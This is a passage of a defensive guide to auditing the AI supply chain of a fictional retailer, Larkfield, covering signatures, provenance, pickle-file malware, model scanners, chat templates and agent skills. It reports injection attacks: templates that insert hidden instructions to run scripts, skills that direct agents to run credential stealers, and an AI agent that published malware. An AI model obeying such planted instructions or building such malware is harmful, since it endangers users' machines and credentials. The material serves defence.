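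An auditor who receives an AI-BOM should treat it as one more source to merge with the others. Even a complete one lists only a system's components. Friedman and Leiserson point out that it can't fully capture a system whose agents start, call outside tools and disappear at runtime.

### Pinning the revision and checking the hash

After listing the components, the auditor checks where each file came from, starting with exactly which version Larkfield requested. Model hubs keep a history of changes, and a download command that gives only a model's name normally fetches the latest version. The publisher, or an intruder who takes over the publisher's account, can replace the file at any time. The auditor therefore searches Larkfield's code for download commands and checks that each one gives a full commit identifier, a string that refers to one fixed state of the files. A branch name such as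 "main" or a version label isn't enough, because the publisher can later point either one at different files.

Next, the auditor hashes the file in the running service, because copies in storage or on an engineer's laptop may differ. The auditor also downloads the pinned revision to a separate machine, hashes it there and compares the two hashes. Hashing only reads a file's bytes, so it doesn't run the instructions inside a pickle.

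Larkfield's embedding model fails the first check because the download command doesn't specify a revision. The auditor searches the publisher's history and identifies the file the assistant is running as a revision from May, because the hashes match. The publisher has changed the file twice since then, so the next build will download a version that nobody at Larkfield has examined.

### Checking the signature

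Because an intruder could have replaced the copy on the hub, the auditor also looks for a signature. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation developed the main standard for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way for organisations to verify that models are authentic and have not been tampered with.

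The publisher's signing tool first hashes every file in the model's folder. It then writes each file's path and hash into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The tool signs this manifest, so one signature can cover weights, settings and documentation.

Publishers can sign files with a conventional private key or with Sigstore, an open-source signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties that account to a temporary key and expires within minutes, then records the signing in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The publisher has no long-lived key to steal, but a thief who gets into the account can still sign files. The log helps catch this only if somebody monitors it for signatures the publisher didn't make.

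To verify a signature, the auditor recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature on the manifest. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also requires the auditor to specify the signer's expected identity and the service that verified it. The auditor should get that identity from somewhere other than the download, such as the publisher's website, because a stranger's signature will pass if the identity is copied from the signature itself.

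Auditors should also look for files outside the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and other supporting files. An attacker can then alter the unsigned files to change how a model behaves without invalidating its signature. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it at the time of use blocks this attack.

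A valid signature shows who published a file and that it hasn't changed since, but it is no evidence that the file is safe. An attacker can sign a malicious model with their own key, and a legitimate publisher can release one after a break-in.

For each signature, the auditor should record the signature algorithm, the key type and size, and the hash algorithm. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. If the algorithms are later named, Larkfield can use these records to find any signatures it can no longer trust.

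### Adoption on model hubs

Signing is more established for ordinary packages than for models. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) lists PyPI and Maven, the main public package collections for Python and Java, among the places that use Sigstore. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's data-science site, that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. On Hugging Face, each publisher decides whether to sign. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced that the company had signed all its Command models there. There seems to be no published count of signed models across Hugging Face.

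Signatures also offer no protection unless they are checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking is still a manual step when servers download models. One exception is an add-on that verifies a model's signature before a service starts on Kubernetes, a system for running containers. The add-on acts only on services that an administrator has marked, so an auditor who finds it installed should check which services are marked.

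### Checking the build record

A build record, also called provenance, describes how a file was built. It lists the build service, the source code revision, the hash of the file and usually the inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how far a reader can trust such a record. At Build Level 1 the record exists. At Level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs it. At Level 3 the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key inaccessible to the build steps, so that someone who controls those steps can't forge the record.

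The auditor compares the hash in the build record with the file in service, then checks that the build service and source repository are the expected ones. A genuine record from a stranger's copy of the repository would pass the hash comparison but fail the repository check. Published SLSA figures for model hubs are as hard to find as signing figures, and the auditor should expect most downloaded models to have no build record.

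These are the results for four of Larkfield's artifacts:

| Artifact | Exact revision | Hash | Signature | Build record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway library | Fixed in the lock file | Matches | Valid, expected publisher | Names the expected repository |
| Embedding model | Not fixed, identified afterwards | Matches a revision from May | None published | None |
| Language model (GGUF) | Fixed | Matches | None published | Model page names only the conversion program's release |
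| Adapter | Build number in the file name | Nothing to compare it with | None | Build log without an output hash |

The adapter is the easiest to fix, because Larkfield makes it. The auditor can't tell whether the adapter on the server is the one the pipeline produced, and every employee can overwrite the file. The pipeline should record the hashes of the base model, the support tickets and the finished adapter, and sign that record.

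### Verifying a converted model

Makers usually release a language model at full precision, and someone else often converts it to GGUF and quantises it, which means rounding the weights so that the model needs less memory. This changes the bytes, so the maker's hash and signature can't be used to check the GGUF file. The person who converted the model can sign the new file, but their signature doesn't prove that they converted it faithfully.

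An auditor could repeat the conversion and compare the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found 198 with usable files. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Only 19 model pages named the release of llama.cpp, the program that did the conversion. The source weights and any calibration data used to guide the rounding were available for at most 148 of the 198.

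They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using the published inputs and the details on the model pages, they reproduced one file exactly. After adding two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on an x86 processor and five on an ARM one. The first detail was the precision the publisher had chosen for each block of weights, which they could read from the finished file. The second was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

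The compiler setting matters because the program searches for the best scale for each small group of weights. A tiny rounding difference can make it choose another scale, which changes the stored bytes. A rebuild can therefore fail to match even when nobody has tampered with the file, so the auditor shouldn't report a mismatch as tampering. Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could distinguish rounding differences from deliberate changes, but a targeted edit went undetected. An exact match is much stronger evidence that the conversion was faithful, although a rebuild from malicious source weights would match too.

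Larkfield could avoid most of this by converting the model itself instead of relying on a stranger's conversion. The quantisation runs on an ordinary processor. The build pipeline could start from the maker's full-precision weights, use a fixed release of llama.cpp and record every setting. The auditor could then check that record.

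## Checking pickle model files for malicious code

Larkfield's embedding model is a pickle file with no signature or build record, so the auditor has to examine the instructions inside it.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a Python object. A small interpreter built into Python, called the pickle machine, carries them out in order. It keeps its working values on a stack, where instructions add values to the top or remove them from it.

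The program below rebuilds a dictionary (a set of named values) with one entry. PyTorch models usually keep their weights in a dictionary.

| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards, top item last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import `OrderedDict` from Python's `collections` module | the `OrderedDict` class |
| 2 | Add an empty list of arguments | the class, the empty arguments |
| 3 | Invoke the class with those arguments | an empty dictionary |
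| 4 | Add the name "scale" | the dictionary, "scale" |
| 5 | Add the number 0.5 | the dictionary, "scale", 0.5 |
| 6 | Alter the dictionary by adding the entry | the dictionary, now with scale = 0.5 |
| 7 | Stop and return the top item | nothing |

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats three kinds of operation as security-sensitive. An import fetches a function or class from the Python software on the machine, an invocation calls it, and an alteration changes an existing object. Steps 1, 3 and 6 are examples of these three kinds.

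Pickle files are dangerous because they can import almost anything. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, a pickle stores only a function's name, not its code, so an attacker can't put a new function in the file. But Python already includes functions that run operating-system commands and others that run any text as Python code, and the pickle machine calls them just as it calls `OrderedDict`. An attacker can therefore store a whole program in the file as text and have Python run it during loading. An alteration can also do harm if it changes something outside the model, such as Python's internal settings.

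A model may still work normally after malicious code in its pickle file has run. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by adding one instruction to a harmless file, so that loading it prints a message and then returns the original data. Larkfield's assistant could still answer questions about tents after code in its embedding model file had copied every password on the server.

A model's pickle program is usually packaged inside another format, so a scanner has to find the program before it can examine it. PyTorch normally saves a ZIP archive that contains one small pickle program and many separate files of numbers, while other libraries package theirs differently. File extensions are an unreliable guide, since a name like `pytorch_model.bin` doesn't show what is inside.

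### Current use and Hugging Face's labels

Safer formats have existed for years, but pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle models in 929 (9.3%) of the repositories. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model had 7.2 million downloads a month.

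The share is probably much higher among older models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 44.9% of popular repositories of any age in March 2025. The study identified formats by file extension, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but an auditor should expect a share above 9.3%.

Hugging Face runs its own scan on uploaded pickle files. The scan lists each file's imports without loading the file, then highlights any that look suspicious. Qin and colleagues recorded these results for the 9,544 models:

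| Hugging Face result | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61.2% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31.4% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7.2% |

They then inspected all 21 "unsafe" models by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models from the YOLO family that use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Scanners flag `getattr` because attackers use it too.

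A "safe" label can also be wrong. In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits reports that it uploaded a test file with a dangerous import to Hugging Face and none of the site's scanners flagged it. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis. The site also runs a separate malware scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file without a badge may be waiting for this scan, or the scan may have failed. A missing badge is therefore not evidence that a file is clean.

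Users still seem to find the scans reassuring. In a survey for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), 39 of 53 practitioners said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub that runs scanners. An auditor who is told that a model came from Hugging Face should ask for the scan label on the exact revision in service, then test the file separately regardless of the label.

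### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader allows a pickle file to import only the items on a fixed list. Any other import stops the loading with an error. A harmful function that isn't on the list therefore never runs, even if the file hasn't been identified as malicious.

The most widely available example is PyTorch's weights-only mode, which permits the functions and classes needed to rebuild arrays of numbers, along with a few simple types. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* states that this mode has been the default since version 2.6. It also warns that the mode doesn't stop a file from crashing the program or using up its resources, and that memory corruption might still be possible.

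Larkfield's inference server runs PyTorch 2.5.1, which doesn't turn on `weights_only` mode by default. Unless Larkfield's engineers turned it on, the server has carried out every instruction in the embedding model each time it started. Larkfield needs to upgrade PyTorch before relying on this mode, because the mode has a published flaw in 2.5.1, CVE-2025-32434.

Even on a newer version, the auditor should check that nobody has switched the restriction off. Code can do this by including `weights_only=False` in a loading command, so the auditor searches for that text in Larkfield's code and the libraries it uses. Kellas and colleagues found that flair, a language-processing library, turns the mode off because its models can't load otherwise. The default also doesn't apply when a program supplies its own pickle module. An administrator can force the restriction on for all of PyTorch's loading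 commands by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1. Another variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, removes the restriction wherever the code doesn't specify a mode.

The main drawback of restricted loaders is that they refuse many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), weights-only mode would have refused at least one model.

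PickleBall is designed to reduce these refusals. It reads the source code of the library that made a model and works out which imports that library's models should need. It builds a separate list of allowed imports for each library, and a shorter list of the functions that a file may call. When a file imports something unexpected, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and continues loading. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the dummy. Building a list took a median of 14 seconds, and the checks slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

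In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall and weights-only mode both blocked every malicious model. PickleBall also blocked 51 of the harmless ones (20.2%), and weights-only mode blocked 95 (37.7%). These rates are higher than the 15.4% partly because the team picked libraries that add their own components to models, which makes the models harder to load safely. The team had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

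Weights-only mode accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four (flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO), so an auditor can often predict from the library whether a model will load. All 76 models from sentence_transformers, a popular library for embedding models, loaded, so Larkfield's embedding model probably should too.

PickleBall's remaining refusals had ordinary causes. Some models contained leftover training records that the library's code doesn't mention, and others referred to the same component by two different names. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of malware, but it still needs an explanation, especially if models of that kind normally load.

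Neither loader removes all risk, because an attacker might find a harmful way to combine functions that the list permits. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack but did not rule one out.

A more immediate problem is that PyTorch's error message may lead an engineer with a deadline to turn the restriction off without checking the file's source. According to the message, loading again with the restriction off "will likely succeed", but users should do this only with a file from a trusted source. If the auditor finds `weights_only=False` in the code, the change history may show that someone added it right after PyTorch refused to load a file.

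### How the scanners work

A model scanner examines a file before anyone loads it. Unlike a restricted loader, it doesn't block harmless models, but it has to identify malicious code correctly, which is harder than enforcing an allowlist.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, checks a file's imports against a list of forbidden ones. Such a list can't cover every dangerous function in every Python library. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on their 84 malicious models, it missed nine, five of which used functions that weren't on its list.

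Fickling, from Trail of Bits, flags every import that isn't on a list of allowed ones. For its machine-learning mode, Trail of Bits built the list by examining the imports in 3,000 files from popular Hugging Face repositories. In the company's own test, this mode caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of harmless ones. The testers made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones, so they may have been less varied than real attacks. Fickling's general safety check is much stricter. Qin and colleagues report that its default list covers only a few basic Python types, so it flags nearly every real model. An audit record of a Fickling scan is therefore incomplete unless it includes the mode used.

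PickleScan combines a list of forbidden imports with a list of allowed ones. Hugging Face contributes to PickleScan's development and uses it for its own labels.

All three scanners judge a file mainly by the names of its imports. *SafePickle* (2026), which proposes a machine-learning scanner, criticises this approach as shallow and reports that existing scanners often flag harmless models. For example, a harmless file and a malicious one can both import `getattr`. A YOLO model calls it to fetch the part of the model that processes an image, whereas an attacker might use it to reach a function that runs commands.

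Qin and colleagues built DITTO to take account of how a file uses each import. It works in four steps:

1. DITTO asks the machine-learning library to open the file as usual, then intercepts the pickle program just before it runs. It therefore finds the same program that the library would have run.
2. It works through the instructions. Routine ones run normally, but for imports, invocations and alterations that could be dangerous it only records what would have happened. Researchers call this a symbolic trace.
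3. It discards the steps that have no connection to anything suspicious. On average this reduces the trace from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It sends the rest to a language model, which describes how the file uses each suspicious import and judges the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

For one malicious model from Hugging Face, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two. The remaining two steps showed the file importing `eval`, which runs text as code, and calling it on a string the attacker supplied. An auditor can check two steps in a few minutes.

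Using a language model also creates risks. DITTO's normally runs on another company's servers, so part of the trace leaves the organisation, which may matter if the model being checked is confidential. An attacker could also hide instructions in the file for the language model to ignore the danger. DITTO still flagged the file when Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, but more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

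### The DITTO benchmark

Qin and colleagues compared the four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Coverage is the share of files that a scanner could read and classify.

| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.162 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.206 |
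| Fickling (default list) | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.247 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.211 |

F1 combines the two kinds of error into one score, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

ModelScan caught 76 malicious files, missed 7 and raised about 37 false alarms, which gives it an F1 score of 0.776 (152 ÷ (152 + 37 + 7)).

The error rates leave out every file that a scanner couldn't read. ModelScan's 8.4% means it missed 7 of the 83 malicious files it read. It couldn't read another 9, so it failed to flag 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17.4%. PickleScan's 0% needs the same correction, because it couldn't read at least seven malicious files. These seven exploit a known weakness in how scanners unpack models, and only DITTO could read them.

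Protect AI's *ModelScan* page lists the scanner's exit codes, the numbers a program returns when it finishes: 0 for a clean scan, 1 for a problem, 2 for a failed scan and 3 for a file type it doesn't support. PickleScan's project page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, gives 0, 1 and 2 the same meanings. A build pipeline that stops only on code 1 will treat unread files as clean and let them through. The auditor should check that Larkfield's pipeline continues only on code 0, and should run ModelScan with `--show-skipped` to list the files it skipped.

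DITTO's results look excellent, but its lead over the other scanners may well be smaller on ordinary files. The team that built DITTO also built the benchmark, and chose many of the files because they were hard cases. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 959 harmless models and had wrongly labelled another 21 "unsafe". Because Hugging Face uses PickleScan, those 21 were almost certain to raise PickleScan's false-positive rate, although removing them would lower it by less than two percentage points. The team also made nine of the malicious files to exploit blind spots in existing scanners, including two that use a blind spot it had discovered.

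The 0% false-negative rate is also based on only 92 malicious files. A scanner that misses 3% of malicious files in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92.

DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that makes the final judgement. The figures in the table are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qin and colleagues also tried two other models:

| Language model in DITTO | False alarms | Malicious files missed | F1 |
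|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (default) | 7 | 0 | 0.966 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.830 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |

The 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed were demonstrations of an attack, which might run a command that only prints a message. GPT-4.1-nano apparently classified them by the damage they did. An auditor should still count them as malicious, because the same method could run a command that deletes a database.

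Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no errors, but it may still make some on new files. Anyone who uses DITTO should record which language model it ran with and test that combination on known malicious and harmless files before relying on it.

The default model raised 20 false alarms across the three runs. In 13 of them, the trace didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless. In the other 7, the model's written explanation described ordinary behaviour, but its verdict was "likely malicious". An auditor who reads the explanation as well as the verdict would spot most of those quickly.

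### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Almost 9% of the files in the benchmark are malicious. The share in real collections is probably far smaller, so the scanners' precision would be lower in practice. Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 readable files, 10 of them malicious. ModelScan would wrongly flag 4.9% of the 9,990 harmless files, or about 490, and catch about 9 of the malicious ones. The last column assumes that a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

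| Scanner | Malicious files caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Time to check all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 | about 490 | 1.8% | 83 hours |
| PickleScan | 10 | about 2,870 | 0.3% | 480 hours |
| DITTO | 10 | about 70 | 12.5% | 13 hours |

Even with DITTO, seven out of eight alerts would be false. Its F1 would fall from 0.966 to about 0.22 without any change to the scanner, so a benchmark F1 score is a poor guide to how useful a scanner will be in practice. DITTO would take almost 12 hours to scan the 10,000 files, compared with 27 minutes for ModelScan, but it would save about 70 hours of human work.

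The same arithmetic applies to a single file. If one in a thousand comparable models is malicious, an alarm from PickleScan raises the chance that Larkfield's embedding model is malicious from 0.1% to about 0.35%. That is enough to justify reading the flagged instructions, but not accusing the publisher. A clean result from ModelScan lowers the chance to about 0.01%.

These estimates assume that attackers don't adapt. ModelScan and PickleScan are free, so an attacker can run both on a malicious file and keep changing it until neither flags it. A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the attacker has done this.

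### Choosing how to load a model

Restricted loaders did better than scanners at stopping malicious files, and a file format that can't hold instructions avoids the problem altogether. The auditor should therefore check whether Larkfield uses the safest of these options that works for each model.

1. **Use safetensors if possible.** Safetensors is a format that stores only weights and a description of their layout, with no instructions to run. Hugging Face developed it, and Trail of Bits has audited it. Many repositories offer the same model in both formats, so the auditor should confirm which file the server actually loads and ask Larkfield to delete the pickle copy. Files in other formats can still be harmful in other ways, so a safetensors model needs its own checks.

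2. **Otherwise, use a restricted loader.** Larkfield should run a current version of PyTorch in weights-only mode. Before loading the file, the auditor can run `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint()`, a PyTorch function that lists the imports that aren't on the allowed list. It can miss types that the file creates during loading, but the loader will still refuse those. If the list contains one or two well-known items, an engineer can read their source code and permit them individually. Larkfield shouldn't turn the restriction off to get a model working.

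3. **If the model won't load that way, scan it and read what the scanner flags.** Fickling can trace a pickle program without running it, or translate it into readable Python. For each flagged import, the auditor notes which function the file calls, what arguments it passes and what happens to the result. A harmless file normally uses the result to build part of the model. It is a bad sign if the file calls a function and then ignores what it returns, or if the arguments contain commands, web addresses or long strings of code. The auditor should record the reason for accepting each import, because "false positive" on its own gives the next auditor nothing to check.

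4. **If doubts remain, load the file only in isolation.** This applies when no scanner can read the file or nobody can explain a flagged instruction. The engineers load it on a disposable virtual machine that has no network connection, passwords or customer data. If the model works there, they can save its weights as safetensors, copy out only that file and delete the machine. A quiet test doesn't prove that the original was harmless, since malicious code may wait for a certain date or a network connection. Larkfield should keep the original off its other machines, and if the model can't run without the unexplained code, it should choose another model.

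If the auditor confirms at any stage that a file is malicious, Larkfield should keep a copy as evidence and stop using it.

Larkfield's embedding model has no safetensors version, so the auditor starts with the second option. On a test machine with an up-to-date PyTorch, the list of disallowed imports contains only a function that opens network connections. Loading an embedding model doesn't require this function. The auditor traces the file with Fickling and finds that its code connects to an unfamiliar address and never uses the result in the model, which is enough to report the file as malware.

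The live server has already loaded the file without restrictions, possibly many times since May, so withdrawing the file isn't enough. The auditor tells Larkfield straight away. Its staff should disconnect the server, replace every password and key the server could read, and search the network logs for that address.

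## Checking configuration files, chat templates, weights and agent skills

Larkfield has to replace its malicious embedding model, and an engineer suggests one in safetensors format. That keeps code out of the weights file, but the model's repository also contains settings and two Python files, which can still do harm. An attacker can use several kinds of file besides pickles:

| Carrier | When it takes effect | What it can cause |
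|---|---|---|
| Python files in a model repository | When a program loads the model with permission to run them | Anything the program's account can do |
| Dataset loading script | When an older library loads the dataset | The same, usually on a build or training machine |
| Chat template | Before every reply | Hidden instructions to the model |
| Data after the weights | Only when another program or a person extracts it | A malicious program on the machine |
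| Agent skill | When an agent reads it | Anything the agent's tools and accounts can do |
| Instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` | When a coding agent starts work in that folder | The same, often on an engineer's laptop |

### Python code in model repositories

Some models have a design that standard loading software doesn't support, so their publishers supply Python files that build the model. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. It finds them through the `auto_map` entry in the model's `config.json`.

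ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises research by the security company JFrog on an attack through this route. An AI agent published a fake Llama model on Hugging Face on 24 November 2026. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing the agent. The model's Python code collected passwords and keys from any machine that loaded the model, then uploaded them to the attacker's own Hugging Face repository. The agent leaked its own OpenAI key and database password when it tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after publishing it.

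Five hours later the same account published another malicious model, which had no weights, so a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning, but it disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign of real victims.

To check for this, the auditor searches Larkfield's code, start-up commands and container settings for `trust_remote_code`, and every `config.json` for `auto_map`. If Larkfield needs the remote code, someone has to read it, and Larkfield has to pin the revision that person read. Pinning the model isn't always enough, because `auto_map` can refer to Python files in a different repository. Transformers has a separate `code_revision` setting for that case, but keeping a reviewed copy of the files is simpler. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would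 have stopped the theft even after the code ran.

A repository can also include scripts for people to run by hand, and `trust_remote_code` doesn't control these. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model that came with a script, `loader.py`, which downloaded and ran a password-stealing program on Windows. The repository was among the most popular on the site and had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The auditor should therefore ask the engineers which commands they ran when they first tried each model.

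The embedding model that Larkfield's engineer suggested won't load without its two Python files. The engineers find a similar model that Transformers supports directly, so they can leave the setting off.

### Dataset loading scripts

Datasets can also carry code. Older versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library could run a Python script from the dataset's repository to download and arrange the data. Version 4.0, released in 2025, removed this feature. The auditor checks which version is installed on every machine that trains or tests models, because an old training environment can stay in use for years. If Larkfield still depends on a script, an engineer can run it once in isolation, save the result in a data-only format such as Parquet, and use that copy from then on.

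Upgrading the library doesn't fix flaws in the code that Larkfield's engineers wrote to read datasets, so the auditor looks for places where that code loads pickles or treats text from a dataset as a command or file path. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company describes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), involved a malicious dataset. Larkfield trains only on its own support tickets, which contain no scripts.

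### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that converts a conversation into the exact text a model reads. It marks who wrote each message and usually adds a list of available tools. GGUF files store it under the key `tokenizer.chat_template`. Repositories with safetensors or PyTorch weights normally store it in `chat_template.jinja` or `tokenizer_config.json`.

A template can add text to a conversation without the user seeing it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports attackers doing this. Düzgün's security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Five contained malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Despite the title, the number of victims is unknown, because one person can download a model several times and never run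 it.

Three of the five models came from an account called timdedid. If a user's message contained a certain phrase, their templates inserted a false system instruction that told the model to download and run a script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the phrase was "What is", so an ordinary question would have triggered the instruction. The attack could work only if the model was controlling an agent that could run commands. The other two models came from an account called Mir2k. Their templates told the model to begin every answer with a command that the user was meant to copy and run.

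Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories. The five malicious ones are about one in 45,000 of these, and an even smaller share of the total. But the scan could find only the patterns Düzgün knew to look for, so five is a minimum.

Larkfield's assistant can use the order server, though it can't run commands on a computer. A malicious chat template could add an instruction to issue a refund whenever a customer types a particular phrase. The chat history would look normal because it wouldn't include that instruction. Larkfield therefore needs to log the full text that reaches the model as well as the messages that customers see.

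The auditor extracts the template without loading the model and compares it with the one in the original maker's repository. Converters sometimes change a template for good reasons, such as fixing a bug, so each difference needs an explanation. These are warning signs:

- instructions that have nothing to do with formatting a conversation or using tools
- conditions that depend on particular words in a user's message
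- commands, web addresses or long strings of unreadable text

Running a few test conversations through the template is useful, but it would miss malicious behaviour triggered by an unusual phrase. Reading the template is more reliable, and most are short enough to read in a few minutes.

The auditor also checks which program processes the template. Templates are written in Jinja, and a program that runs Jinja without restrictions may let a malicious template run code on the server. JFrog's first fake model included a template that attempted this. Transformers blocks it by running templates in a restricted mode, but some other inference servers do not. Düzgün explains that the C++ programs that run GGUF files have no Python for such a template to reach. Neither protection stops a template from adding instructions in ordinary words.

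At Larkfield, the GGUF template differs from the maker's in two lines, which correct how it formats tool results. The change is harmless, but nobody had recorded it. The auditor recommends that Larkfield keep a reviewed template in its own repository and have the inference server use it instead.

### Data after the weights

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table that gives the position and size of each tensor (a block of weights). Software that loads the file reads weights only from those positions, so an attacker can add a whole program after the last tensor and the model will still load and work normally.

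Mir2k did this with both of its models. The added program gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. In one model, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. The command in the model's answers extracted the program from the file and started it.

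Extra data is easy to detect, because the file's own table shows where the weights should end:

expected file size = start of the weights + end of the farthest tensor, measured from that start

Suppose the weights start at byte 5,900,000 and the farthest tensor ends 4,100,000,000 bytes later. The file should be 4,105,900,000 bytes long, apart from a few bytes of padding. If it is 4,117,370,000 bytes long, it has about 11.47 million bytes after the last tensor that the model doesn't need. Düzgün's free tool, `gguf-radar`, performs this check and examines the template without running anything. It can also build a clean copy with the same weights. The copy has a different hash, so the auditor records both hashes.

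Safetensors files don't have this weakness, because the loader rejects a file whose tensors don't fill it exactly. In both formats, though, the length check can't detect malware hidden in the least significant digits of the weights, because this doesn't change the file's length. Düzgün notes that researchers demonstrated this technique in 2021. Something else still has to extract the malware and run it, so the auditor should also look for scripts and templates that read the model file as ordinary data.

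The Mir2k case shows why one inspection isn't enough. The account first uploaded the models with clean templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. A reviewer who checked only the template on 25 November would have approved it. Anyone who downloaded the models before the change has the hidden program but not the instruction that activates it.

Removing a model from one site leaves any copies elsewhere in place. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that one of the malicious files was still available from Ollama, another site for sharing models. The file had a different name there but the same hash, so Larkfield's staff should search their machines for malicious files by hash.

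Larkfield's GGUF file is exactly as long as it should be.

### Agent skills that change after review

An agent skill can do harm without containing any code, because the agent follows the skill's instructions using its own tools. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. The resulting activity can look like the agent's normal work.

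Attackers exploited this on a large scale in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account that copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a repository with a similar name. The copies, harmless at first, appeared on skills.sh, a public skill registry, on 5 July and then began to collect installations. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched for passwords and keys in more than 100 places.

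The main file of each skill still described legitimate work and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing, so someone who read only that file would have seen nothing wrong. Several of the skills also referred to one another. The setup guide described its own method as the only supported way to install Paperclip, which steered agents away from the genuine package.

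The registry's counter showed 1.7 million installations of the skills by 2 August. That total combines several skills and counts repeat installations, so Zenity Labs doesn't know how many people the attack affected. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed online for 22 days after they became malicious. The registry and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, although copies may remain on users' machines.

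The campaign wasn't an isolated case. Zenity (2026) announced on 6 August that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, almost a third of the dangerous skills delivered malware. Zenity also found hundreds of reserved but empty package names, possibly intended for later attacks.

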